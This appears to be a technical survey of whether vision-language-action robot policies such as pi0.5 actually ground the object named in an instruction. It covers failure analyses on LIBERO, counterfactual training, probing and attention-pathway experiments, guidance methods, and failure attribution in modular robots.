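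Demonstrations with the object in different places would separate a policy that relies on the instruction alone from a grounded one, as a simple case shows. Suppose a movement is a single number, $+1$ for a reach to the left and $-1$ for a reach to the right, and a share $q$ of the demonstrations for "pick up the soup" go right because the soup is there. A policy that predicts one number from the instruction alone has a mean squared error of at least $4q(1-q)$, which is 0 when the soup is always on the left and 1 when it is equally often on either side. A grounded policy has no error in either case. A flow-matching policy can keep both movements as options, but it still can't determine which to use from the instruction alone.

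More demonstrations of the same kind shouldn't help, because they leave $q$ at zero. Chen and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 25%, 50% and 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations, and success on position swaps barely changed in three suites and fell in the fourth.

The version of $\pi_{0.5}$ released for LIBERO succeeded in 91% to 99% of trials with reworded instructions, depending on the suite, but in only 9% to 47% with position swaps. GR00T N1.7 never exceeded 2.2% on these swaps.

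They also corrected a fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code, which on instruction swaps gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the new task. With the fault fixed, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 11% to 53% of instruction swaps. The fault may help explain why Xu and colleagues reported only 0% to 1%, although other policies in their comparison scored too high to have received the wrong instruction throughout. Position swaps keep the original instruction, so the fault did not affect them.

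### What the arm does when it fails

Chen and colleagues then examined what $\pi_{0.5}$ did in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. Some trials moved the target, and others changed the verb, the object or the destination. An annotator compared the model's behavior in each trial with the original task, the requested task and the other training tasks.

| What $\pi_{0.5}$ did | Trials | Share |
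|---|---|---|
| The scene's original task | 200 | 52% |
| Another task from training | 59 | 15% |
| A mixture of familiar tasks | 5 | 1% |
| What the change required, or nearly | 101 | 27% |
| No coherent movement | 16 | 4% |

Robots showed familiar behavior in 69% of trials, or 87% when leaving out two kinds of trial in which familiar behavior could still be correct. A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the trials and agreed on whether the behavior was familiar in 91% of them. The 69% and 87% figures depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often a robot would fail in use. They do show that failures were rarely a general loss of ability.

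The 59 switches to another task also show that the policy responded to the words, since a policy that ignored language would have kept doing the original task. When the researchers changed several parts of a LIBERO-Goal instruction at once, $\pi_{0.5}$ did a different training task in 21 of 30 trials.

In the LIBERO-Object trials, the researchers kept the instruction and changed only the scene. When they swapped the target with another object, $\pi_{0.5}$ repeated its original behavior in 25 of 30 trials. When they moved the target 10 cm and put nothing in its place, the arm followed it in 25 of 30. In nine more trials, they put another object in the target's usual place, then shifted that object by 10 cm. The arm went to the substitute at its shifted position in all nine.

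Although there were only nine trials, they show that the arm was not simply replaying a memorised path, because it would then have closed on empty space. It seems to have used the instruction to choose a place and its cameras to find whatever object was near it, much as SmolVLA homed in on objects within their regions. The grasp can therefore look careful and well aimed even when the object is the wrong one.

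### Same instruction, different movement

If the demonstrations can't separate the two policies, the remedy is to add some that can. Chen and colleagues call theirs Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT). CAST, described earlier, keeps an image and changes the instruction. ECT keeps the instruction and changes the scene so that the old movement no longer works. In simulation, it does this as follows:

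1. A program mirrors the scene of an existing demonstration, and sometimes also shifts the objects.
2. It transforms the path of the gripper in the same way.
3. A controller replays the new path in the new scene, and the program keeps the demonstration only if the task succeeds.
4. During training, each original demonstration and its altered partner go into the same update, which adds their errors together.

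Chen and colleagues' early attempts on LIBERO-Object failed. Mirroring the scenes from front to back cut success in the familiar scenes from 94% to 24%. They attribute this to the most prominent objects staying in similar parts of the camera image, so that the policy received two scenes that looked alike but needed different movements. It could no longer rely on the instruction, and it had no visible cue to use instead. Mirroring from left to right kept success at 93%, and adding a shift to the front-back mirror raised it to 97%, which supports the explanation.

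Making the scenes distinguishable was not enough by itself, as success on position swaps stayed at 1% to 8% in those small trials. The large gains came when the researchers trained on all four suites together. The table gives success on position swaps, averaged over three training runs.

| Training of $\pi_{0.5}$ | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
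| Altered demonstrations added | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% |
| Same data, trained in pairs | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the new data, but pairing can matter more where suitable data already exist. CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out chains of tasks, has demonstrations of the same instruction in rooms with different layouts. In a single training run, pairing these demonstrations, without adding new ones, raised the share of completed five-task chains from 58% to 76%.

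Chen and colleagues trained policies for a real robot arm to put a named object, one of four on the table, into a box. Each policy learned from 400 demonstrations. One was trained on 100 per object in a single layout, and the others on 25 per object in each of four layouts (the original and three mirrored versions).

| Test on the real arm | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
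| Familiar layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Objects and box in new positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Coffee can and Coke can exchanged | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

For the last row, the researchers trained separate versions of the ECT policies without the layout that matched the exchange. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over more layouts raised successes from 3 to 30, which is far too large a difference to be luck. The further rise from 30 to 35 could be chance. These figures count finished tasks rather than reaches, so they don't show how often the single-layout policy reached for the wrong object and how often it missed.

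This result also limits what we can conclude about robots in general from the earlier failures. The single-layout and four-layout policies started from the same pretrained model, $\pi_{0.5}$, so the failure at new positions came from the narrow fine-tuning data, not the model itself. Chen and colleagues did not test general-purpose policies without task-specific fine-tuning.

ECT also teaches a policy only the distinctions that its data require. Chen and colleagues repeated the LIBERO-Spatial trials in which the instruction named a new destination. The released policy put the bowl in the old destination in 29 of 30 trials, and the ECT policy did so in 3. But when the instruction named a different object to pick up, both policies still picked up the bowl. Every LIBERO-Spatial instruction names the same black bowl, so mirroring a scene and keeping its instruction doesn't train the policy to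 use the object's name.

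## Inside the robot policies: whether the named object is represented and used

A robot that closes its gripper on the butter when asked for the soup may have lost the word "soup". It may also have kept the word without connecting it to the can, or made the connection and moved on some other basis. Each of these faults calls for different evidence from inside the network:

1. Is the word encoded? A probe can test this by trying to recover the name from the network's internal activity.
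2. Is the word connected to the right part of the image? If so, moving the object or changing the name should change the activity at the object's place in the image.
3. Does that connection steer the arm? To find out, researchers have to block or replace part of the network's activity and see where the robot goes.

### Probes for the requested object

Jiang and colleagues looked for the requested object's name inside $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, which had mostly gone to the habitual object in their instruction swaps. Using the same ten simulated scenes, they asked for each of the six objects in reach, which gave 60 combinations. At every layer, they averaged the network's vectors for the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the instruction. A linear probe then gave each possible object a score and picked the highest:

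$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c\,(x^\top W + b)_c,$$

where $x$ is the averaged vector and training sets the weights $W$ and $b$. On examples left out of the probe's training, accuracy was essentially perfect, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned on LIBERO. Fine-tuning had therefore not erased the name.

This answers only the first question, and a network could pass the test without using its cameras. Every instruction was "pick up the … and place it in the basket". If each word is one token, the average for "milk" at the network's input is

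$$x_{\text{milk}} = \frac{c + e_{\text{milk}}}{10},$$

where $c$ is the sum of the vectors for the nine shared words and $e_{\text{milk}}$ is the vector for "milk". Replacing "milk" with "butter" changes only the last term, so a probe can distinguish the two instructions before the network has processed either of them.

Researchers use several controls to interpret a probe's score. Testing on held-out examples, as Jiang and colleagues did, shows that the probe hasn't just memorised its training set. Giving each item an arbitrary label shows how much a probe can learn by itself. For a claim about grounding, the most useful control would be to run the same probe on the word vectors before any image information has reached them. If it scores just as well there, its success is not evidence that the network found the milk. Jiang and colleagues describe no such control, and they state that their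 probes don't show whether the policy uses the name or whether it has connected the name to the right object.

A second probe, which predicted the scene from the same instruction tokens, is more informative. In the real-robot version, all six scenes used the same six names, so guesses based on the words alone would be right one time in six. The probe was almost always right, so information from the image must have reached the instruction tokens. But each scene stayed fixed while the instruction changed, so the probe may only have learned to distinguish six pictures. A better test of grounding would be whether a probe can predict the named object's position in layouts that were not in its training data.

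Jiang and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the instruction tokens came from the name and how much from the scene. They split the activity into 12 components and calculated

$$U_{\text{target}} = R^2_{ST} - R^2_S, \qquad U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{ST} - R^2_T,$$

where $R^2_S$, $R^2_T$ and $R^2_{ST}$ are the shares of a component's variation explained by the scene, the target's name, and both together. In $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuning raised the scene's unique share and lowered the name's in all 12 components, at every layer they analysed from the second onwards. The name was still easy to recover, but it accounted for less of the activity. That fits a policy that follows the scene, although a small signal can still have a large effect on movement.

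They also describe an earlier study by Bryce Grant, Xijia Zhao and Peng Wang, who could decode the type of prompt from $\pi_{0.5}$ even though the prompt only weakly affected the policy's behavior. This could mean that the policy encodes the name but doesn't use it, or that the name has two opposing effects that cancel out and leave the arm in the same place.

### Whether the name finds the object

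*Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested the second question by measuring *name attention*, the attention from the tokens of an object's name to each patch of the main camera's image. The researchers divided the average attention on the object's patches by the average over the whole image. If attention were spread evenly over the image's 256 patches, an object covering four of them would get about 1.6% of it. At a ratio of 6.4, the same object would get 10%.

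They moved nine objects from their training positions and measured the ratio at the new positions. As a control, they repeated the measurement on the same patches with an instruction that named a different object, since a bright or unusual object might attract attention regardless of the instruction.

| Policy | Attention to the moved object, when named | Same object, when another is named |
|---|---|---|
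| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 6.38 | 1.30 |
| $\pi_0$ | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |

Only $\pi_{0.5}$ gave the moved object much more attention than the rest of the image, and only when the instruction named it. When a wine bottle moved, the share of attention at its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Naming the object made no useful difference in $\pi_0$. The result for $\pi_0$-FAST is less clear, because naming the object doubled the object's relative attention but left it close to the image average.

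All three $\pi$ policies build on the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose name attention also follows moved objects. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO, the base version of $\pi_{0.5}$ still had this ability, but the base versions of $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST had already lost it. Narrow fine-tuning on LIBERO therefore can't explain this difference, though it may explain why $\pi_{0.5}$ usually goes to the object's old location.

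These averages could miss a few attention heads that do track the object, so a low average is weak evidence that no head does. $\pi_{0.5}$ has 144 heads, eight in each of its 18 layers. If one head gave all its attention to a four-patch object, its own ratio would be 64, but it would add only about 0.4 to the average.

A separate measurement strengthens the evidence for the contrast between $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_0$. The researchers changed only the object's name in the instruction and recorded how much each image token changed. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the tokens covering the originally named object and its replacement typically changed 1.6 to 2 times as much as those covering neither. In $\pi_0$, they changed only about half as much as the rest. The effect of the name is therefore concentrated on the relevant parts of the image in $\pi_{0.5}$, but not in $\pi_0$.

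Yet $\pi_{0.5}$ moved to the old position in most trials where objects were swapped. Either the connection between name and object does not affect the arm's movement, or something else overrides its effect.

### Blocking the two pathways

In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction can reach the action component in two ways. Image tokens can take in information from the instruction and pass it on, which *Seeing Is Not Reaching* calls the grounding pathway. The action tokens can also attend to the instruction tokens directly. The researchers blocked each pathway in turn by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, leaving the image and instruction unchanged.

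If the arm did not use grounding, blocking the grounding pathway should not change the number of reaches. If the direct pathway pulled the arm to the old place, blocking that pathway should increase the number of reaches. The researchers tested both predictions on position swaps in five LIBERO-Object tasks, with 200 trials per condition. As before, a trial counted as a reach if the gripper first closed on the requested object. In two of the tasks, the swap had put that object at LIBERO-Object's other usual target position, so closes on it were not counted as reaches and appear in the last column instead.

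| Policy and pathway blocked | Reached the moved object | Closed at its old place | Closed elsewhere, or not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, none | 29 | 119 | 52 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, grounding | 0 | 112 | 88 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, direct | 64 | 61 | 75 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, both | 4 | 86 | 110 |
| $\pi_0$, none | 0 | 197 | 3 |
| $\pi_0$, grounding | 0 | 126 | 74 |
| $\pi_0$, direct | 0 | 198 | 2 |

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated all 29 reaches, and blocking the direct pathway raised the number to 64. So $\pi_{0.5}$ was already using its connection between the name and the object, but the direct pathway often overrode it. In $\pi_0$, whose name attention doesn't follow the object, blocking the direct pathway made almost no difference.

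The increase is stronger evidence than the drop. Blocking attention puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, which could lower performance simply by damaging the network. Such damage is much less likely to make an arm reach the right object more often. With the direct pathway blocked, $\pi_{0.5}$ also reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes, so the block did little general harm. In a repeat of the experiment with the grounding pathway blocked, the arm still made 213 of 250 reaches in the original scenes. That block did some harm, but not enough to explain the fall to zero in the swapped scenes.

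These results also show why the standard LIBERO test can't reveal the conflict. When the object is in its usual place, both pathways lead the robot there, and either one is usually enough to complete the task.

To find out what the direct pathway carries, the researchers gave the action tokens and the image tokens different instructions. In one position swap, the image tokens received the correct instruction, for the orange juice. When the action tokens received the instruction for a second object, the gripper first closed at that object's position in training in 16 of 50 trials. It never did so when the action tokens received the orange juice instruction or no instruction. The direct pathway can therefore steer the arm to a specific position learned from training.

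Information from the target's name seems to spread through the whole instruction. Blocking the action tokens' access to only the name left 30 reaches, almost the same number as with no block. The other words are identical in every LIBERO-Object instruction, but their tokens can take in information from the name before the action tokens use them.

But the direct pathway isn't the only cause of the errors. Even with both pathways blocked, so that no information from the instruction reached the action tokens, the gripper closed at the old place in 86 of 200 trials. Some of $\pi_{0.5}$'s errors may therefore come from a scene shortcut, in which the policy moves the arm to its usual destination based on the image alone.

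The same experiment shows that attention can be misleading. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the reaches, but the action tokens' attention to the object hardly changed (in the typical trial, it was 1.04 times its original level). Measuring only that attention would have missed the improvement.

### Pathway-Separated Guidance

If the two pathways favor different actions, strengthening one and weakening the other might improve the robot's performance. Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) is a method based on this idea, and it requires no further training or information about the object's location.

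Let $v$ be the shift that $\pi_{0.5}$ predicts at one step of flow matching. PSG predicts the shift twice more, each time with one connection blocked, and takes the differences:

$$v_g = v - v_{\text{no grounding}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{no direct}}.$$

For $v_{\text{no grounding}}$, the main camera's image tokens cannot draw on the names of objects in the instruction. For $v_{\text{no direct}}$, the action tokens cannot draw on the instruction at all. The robot then uses

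$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d,$$

with $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, which amplifies the effect of grounding and removes that of the direct pathway.

Suppose a shift is a single number, where $+1$ leads to the old place and $-1$ to the moved object. The intact network predicts 0.5. It predicts 0.6 with grounding blocked and 0.2 with the direct pathway blocked, so $v_g = -0.1$ and $v_d = 0.3$. PSG gives

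$$\tilde{v} = 0.5 + 5 \times (-0.1) - 0.3 = -0.3,$$

which turns the arm towards the object. Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), the method described earlier that amplifies the whole instruction, would make this case worse. If the two effects simply add up, the network predicts $0.5 + 0.1 - 0.3 = 0.3$ with no instruction. CAG with a scale of 1.5 then gives $0.3 + 1.5 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.6$, which is further towards the old place.

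This happened with the alphabet soup. With CAG, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the soup in only 5 of 50 trials, down from 21, and in most of the others the gripper closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. With PSG, it reached the soup in 42. CAG did help with the orange juice, raising reaches from 14 to 47 of 50, so the whole instruction doesn't always steer the policy toward the wrong object.

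| $\pi_{0.5}$ with | Success on standard LIBERO | Reach, position swap: Object | Reach, position swap: Goal | Reach, new instructions (LIBERO-CF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.7% | 22.0% | 75.8% | 17.7% |
| CAG | 87.7% | 26.6% | 66.8% | 24.7% |
| PSG | 95.2% | 52.6% | 87.0% | 30.9% |

On the Object swaps, PSG also raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Reaches still rose, from 14.0% to 46.4%, without the tasks in which objects landed at the other usual target position, so the gain doesn't depend on those tasks. Reaches also rose from 18.2% to 42.5% on trials that shared no task or starting position with the ones used to choose $a$ and $b$, so the gain doesn't come only from choosing them to suit the test. However, in the LIBERO-CF suite with different bowls and background objects, CAG reached the named object slightly more often than PSG (41.9% compared with 38.8%).

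PSG can only amplify a connection that the network already has. With PSG applied to $\pi_0$, the arm reached the moved object in 6 of 500 trials. PSG also failed for some objects in $\pi_{0.5}$, such as the BBQ sauce, which the gripper never reached in 50 position swaps, with or without PSG. In all ten images the researchers examined, some other object's name drew more attention to the sauce than the words "BBQ sauce" did.

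The same happened with the ketchup and the salad dressing, and PSG reached the tomato sauce in only 1 of 50 trials. It reached the other six objects in between 48% and 100% of trials. The researchers did not report name attention for those three condiments, but the pattern suggests that $\pi_{0.5}$ has trouble telling the sauces apart by name. The arm's range probably doesn't explain the failures with the salad dressing, because RSS, a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that other researchers had fine-tuned to rely more on language, reached it in 49 of 50 trials.

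Even a correct signal may be too weak. When targets in LIBERO-Goal had moved more than 30 cm, PSG reached them in 50% of trials, up from 24%. Replacing $v_g$ with a push in the true direction of the object raised this to 81%. But the robot finished the task in only 18% of those trials, so it had difficulties beyond choosing the right destination.

### Replacing the whole internal state

Chen and colleagues checked whether the network internally represented the wrong task. They took 45 LIBERO-Goal trials in which a changed instruction had led $\pi_{0.5}$ to do another task from training. For each trial, they recorded the *keys and values*, the numbers that the vision-language part of the network makes available to the action tokens. They compared these with the keys and values that each of the ten training instructions produced in the same scene.

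In 34 of the 45 trials, the closest match was the task the robot actually did. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22. The internal state therefore contained information about the robot's mistake that the wording did not.

A match could be a by-product of the choice rather than its cause, so they also replaced the state while the robot was moving. The robot had one LIBERO-Object task and its usual scene, but at every decision the action component received keys and values recorded at the start of another task. They tested all 50 combinations in which the second task's object was also in the scene, with four trials each. The arm ended nearer the second object than the original in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of the 200 controls. A similar replacement in GR00T N1.7 redirected 121 of 200 trials, again with none in the controls.

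This shows that the state can steer the arm, but not which part of the state does so. The replacement contained the other task's image as well as its instruction, so it could have sent the arm to a place in that image without identifying any object in the current one. No robot completed the second task, which is unsurprising because the action component kept receiving the same outdated picture and could not adjust to the objects' real positions.

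The two tasks' training layouts may also explain why the result was often all or nothing. In $\pi_{0.5}$, 25 combinations redirected the arm in all four trials and 21 in none. LIBERO-Object has two target positions, and if both tasks used the same one, an arm that followed the new state perfectly would still go to the original object.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used recorded frames from their real robot arm to test the effects of words and images separately. Replacing only the part of the network's state that came from the instruction redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 cases, compared with about one fifth when they replaced only the part that came from the image. The robot didn't carry out these movements, so the test shows which way the arm would have started to move but not where it would have ended up.

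In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Aiden Swann and colleagues tried a more selective replacement. They took image tokens from a run of $\pi_{0.5}$ with one instruction and inserted them into a run with another, which could redirect the arm to the first run's target. This supports the idea that image tokens carry the choice of object to the action component. Later text tokens also contained information about the target's location.

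### VLA-Trace's attention knockouts

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked similar pathways in $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA, an older policy on which OpenVLA-OFT is based. They used the ordinary LIBERO tasks, with 200 trials for each suite.

| Policy and connection blocked (% successful) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, none | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
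| $\pi_{0.5}$, from words to actions | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, between words and images | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, both of these | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, from images to actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, none | 75.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
| OpenVLA, from words to actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, from images to actions | 44.0 | 32.5 | 16.0 | 1.0 |

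The Goal suite is the most useful here because a policy needs the instruction to choose between the suite's tasks. $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded in 96.5% of trials with the direct connection from words to actions blocked. The instruction must therefore have reached the action component through the image tokens, which agrees with the finding that the direct connection is almost unnecessary in familiar scenes.

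The exception is the Long suite, where success fell to 39.0%, so longer tasks seem to depend more on the direct pathway. PSG subtracts that pathway's effect too, yet it kept success on Long at 90.0%, perhaps because it also amplifies grounding and leaves the gripper's commands unchanged.

The results on Long also give the clearest warning that blocks in this kind of experiment can do more than remove information. Blocking the exchange between words and images reduced success from 93.5% to zero. Also blocking the action component's access to the words removed even more information, yet success rose back to 71.5%. With only the first block, the words still reached the action component without having been combined with the image, and this unfamiliar input apparently disrupted the movement.

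With both connections blocked, $\pi_{0.5}$ has no access to the instruction, so it should behave as if there were none. On every suite except Object, its success rates were within three points of those Fang and colleagues found when they deleted the instruction.

OpenVLA's complete failure when its action tokens could not draw on the prompt doesn't show that it follows instructions better than $\pi_{0.5}$. Its image tokens come before the words and can draw only on earlier tokens, so they can't carry the instruction to the action tokens. Blocking the prompt also removed the fixed phrases that surrounded the instruction in every training example.

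### How far the results agree

Jiang and colleagues show an example in which the instruction changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but $\pi_{0.5}$'s name attention stays on the tomato sauce. This is compatible with the finding that the model's name attention follows the requested object, because BBQ sauce is the object for which *Seeing Is Not Reaching* also found that name attention fails. A different example could have suggested that name attention does follow the requested object.

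A second disagreement comes from how Jiang and colleagues measured the influence of words. They used attention to estimate how much each kind of input contributes to the action tokens. In $\pi_{0.5}$, instruction tokens supplied 26% to 28% of the total on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot, which they describe as weak. But the measure counts anything that arrives through an image token as visual, including information that token got from the instruction, so it leaves out the pathway that carries the grounding. A larger share for the instruction tokens wouldn't necessarily help, because blocking their direct connection to the action tokens sent the arm to the moved object more often.

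*Seeing Is Not Reaching* and VLA-Trace also seem to conflict on how well the direct pathway works alone. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that with the grounding pathway blocked, $\pi_{0.5}$ still usually reached the object in the original LIBERO-Object scenes. VLA-Trace found that success on LIBERO-Goal dropped to 11.5%, or about chance. Besides using different suites, the two studies blocked the pathway differently. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* blocked information from passing from words to image tokens but not from image tokens to words, while VLA-Trace blocked both directions. The direct pathway may need word tokens that already carry information from the image. If so, it isn't purely verbal, and blocking it also removes some visual information.

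Chen and colleagues' explanation that the instruction retrieves a familiar movement fits the direct pathway well. In the trials where the robot moved, they replaced everything the action component received from the vision-language part of the network, so those trials could not have revealed a second pathway steering the robot towards the correct object. Blocking the pathways separately revealed this conflict between them, but only in simulation, with $\pi_{0.5}$ fine-tuned on LIBERO's narrow demonstrations.

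The direct influence of words on movement may not be a fault in itself. On the real arm, replacing the instruction's part of the internal state redirected the predicted movement about as often in policies trained on four layouts as in one trained on a single layout. But the four-layout policies succeeded far more often when objects were in new positions. If varied training stops the direct pathway from sending the arm to a memorized position, blocking that pathway in the four-layout policies should no longer increase the number of reaches. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* did not test this, since it blocked the pathway only in the standard LIBERO versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_0$.

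## Finding where the error arose in modular and end-to-end robots

Suppose someone asks a household robot for the red cup and it brings the blue one. If the robot runs a modular pipeline, an engineer can use its logs to trace the error to the first module that produced a wrong output from a correct input.

| Part | Correct output | Output that would explain the blue cup |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | fetch a cup, colour red | fetch a cup, with no colour |
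| Detector | a box around the red cup | a box labelled "red cup" around the blue cup |
| Map | the red cup's position | the red cup's old position, where the blue cup now stands |
| Planner | a grasp on the red cup | a grasp on the blue cup beside it |
| Controller | the gripper closes where planned | the gripper drifts and closes on the blue cup |

*Closed-Loop Open-Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation with GPT-4V* (2024) describes a real error of the second kind, in which a detector labelled a doll as a cup. The robot caught the mistake because it checked images of each candidate before continuing.

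### Failure counts for modular robots

In *OK-Robot*, Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) traced where failures arose over 171 trials in ten homes. Their robot stores a CLIP embedding for each point in a map of the room and drives to the point that best matches the requested phrase. There it takes a new picture, and a second model outlines the named object so that the robot can choose a grasp. The wrong object can therefore be selected either when the robot searches the map or when the second model outlines the object.

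The map returned the wrong object in 9.3% of trials, which was the most common single cause of failure, ahead of unsuitable grasps (8.0%) and hardware problems (7.5%). The researchers checked the map's answers before sending the robot out, so the 9.3% counts wrong answers from the map, not wrong objects the robot picked up. Most of the wrong answers came from scenes with similar objects. Small changes of wording could also matter, as when "grey eye glass box" failed but "grey eyeglass box" worked. When the researchers tidied the rooms and left out ambiguous objects, failures at the navigation stage fell from 15% to 4%.

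A newer system had fewer errors of this kind. In TiPToP, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model built for robotics, draws a box around each object and writes the goal as a condition such as On(crackers, tray). Other models estimate shapes and possible grasps, and a planner computes the whole movement. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, ran 173 trials and traced all 55 failures to a part of the system:

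- 31 to missed or unstable grasps
- 13 to wrong estimates of an object's shape
- 6 to the vision-language model, which missed objects or drew bad boxes
- 5 to the planner, which ran out of time

At most six trials (3.5%) failed because the vision-language model picked out the wrong object. That figure would probably be higher in a test that put a look-alike in every scene.

Some studies count failures by stage instead. In *BINDER* (2025), the robot reached the target region in 114 of 120 trials, grasped the object in 102 and put it in the right place in 94. Such counts show the stage at which a trial failed, but not always the cause. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) attributes 43 of 81 failures to handling the object, 21 to navigation and positioning the base, and 17 to planning. A failed grasp may result from poor navigation because, as the paper notes, a robot can drive to the correct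 table and still stop where its arm can't work properly.

### Replacing a part with the true answer

Oracle substitution tests how much one part of a robot's system contributes to its failures by replacing that part's output with the correct answer, rerunning the trials and measuring the gain. *HomeRobot* (2023) did this in simulated homes, where a robot had to find an object, pick it up and put it on another piece of furniture. The robot used either a detector's outlines of the objects and furniture or the true outlines from the simulator. Its skills for moving and placing were either rule-based or learned through reinforcement learning.

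| Success rate | Detector's outlines | True outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based skills | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Learned skills | 0.4% | 14.8% |

Learned skills added 9.7 points when the robot had the true outlines but nothing when it relied on the detector. This is probably because the researchers had trained the skills on true outlines, so the detector's errors were unfamiliar input.

Besides identifying the right object, the true outlines also showed the furniture and the exact shape of everything in view. When the robot used learned skills, they raised the share of trials in which it found the object from 21.7% to 66.6%. Even then, the robot often failed at the last step. It found the destination in 50.9% of trials but completed the task in only 14.8%.

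A simpler example shows why a gain can belong to neither part alone. Suppose a robot succeeds in 50 of 100 trials, and the rest fail for these reasons:

| Trials | Detector | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | wrong | would have worked |
| 10 | correct | wrong |
| 25 | wrong | would also have failed |
| 5 | correct | correct, but something else went wrong |

Fixing only the detector raises success from 0.50 to 0.60, and so does fixing only the planner. Fixing both raises it to 0.95, which is 0.25 more than the two separate gains would give together. The extra 0.25 comes from the trials in which both parts were faulty, perhaps because clutter hid the cup from the detector and also blocked the arm's path.

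An engineer who attributes each failure to the first error in its log would blame the detector for 35 failures and the planner for 10. But repairing either one alone makes ten more trials succeed.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids this dependence on order. It averages what each repair adds over every order in which one could make the repairs. If $v$ is the success rate after a set of repairs, the detector's share is

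$$\tfrac12\,[v(\text{detector}) - v(\text{none})] + \tfrac12\,[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{planner})] = \tfrac12(0.10) + \tfrac12(0.35) = 0.225.$$

The planner's share is also 0.225. By the same rule, the true outlines account for 9.55 points in the HomeRobot table and the learned skills account for 4.85.

These shares divide the credit among the parts, but the gain from repairing one part alone can differ from its share. Fixing only the detector should yield a gain of 0.10. The number of combinations to test also doubles with each added part, so a robot with five parts requires $2^5 = 32$.

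### Judging an end-to-end policy from outside

An end-to-end policy has no detector output to read or replace, so researchers usually classify its failures by watching what it does. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), experts watched videos and assigned causes to the errors, including "semantic confusion" when the robot confused objects. RoboFollow makes a similar distinction with its Intent and Execution scores, which are assigned by rule.

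Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Act World*, partly automated the search for where an error arose. Their program combines the simulator's record of events with a language model's judgement, and attributes each failure to reasoning, physical execution or the combination of the two. The best system they tested succeeded in 52.7% of tasks that mainly required memory and reasoning, 39.0% of those that mainly required skilled movement, and 12.0% of those that required both. If the two abilities had failed independently, the last figure would have been about 21%, but the combined tasks were also longer, which may explain some of the difference.

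All these methods classify behaviour. An expert who sees the arm go to the blue cup instead of the red one can record that the robot confused two objects, but can't tell whether the network misidentified the colour or failed to use the word "red". Blocking pathways inside the network, as described earlier, comes closer to identifying the cause but requires access to its internal activity.

### ReGuide

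Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, found a way to apply something like oracle substitution to an end-to-end policy. They divide success at each stage of a task into two factors:

$$\Pr(S) = \Pr(B)\,\Pr(S \mid B),$$

where $B$ means that the robot gets close to the correct referent and $S$ that it completes the stage. Suppose a policy gets to the right object in 40% of trials and then succeeds in 90% of those. Its overall success rate is 36%. Perfecting its grasp would raise this only to 40%, while always bringing it to the right object could raise it to 90%.

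Their method, ReGuide, leaves the policy's weights unchanged and intervenes while the robot moves:

1. A separate grounding module identifies the requested object and its position.
2. A program adds up the movements the policy has planned and works out which object the gripper is heading for.
3. If that is the wrong object, the program takes over and moves the gripper to a position near the right one. It calculates this position from the places where grasps began in the training demonstrations.
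4. The program discards the policy's old plan and returns control. The policy then receives new camera images and carries out the grasp.
5. The program does the same for the destination when the robot is carrying the object.

Zhang and colleagues tested ReGuide on 16 altered LIBERO tasks, with 50 trials of each. Each task changed only the destination, the scene, or the object, and some of the new objects were ones the policy had never handled in training. ReGuide raised the success rate from 14.0% to 70.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 39.0% to 94.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$, and from 13.0% to 69.1% for GR00T N1.7. Success on unaltered tasks changed by less than a point. Counterfactual Action Guidance, which amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the altered tasks only to 41.4%.

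In these trials the grounding module was an oracle that took the object's identity from the task definition and its position from the simulator. With a camera-based detector instead, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded in 87.5% of trials.

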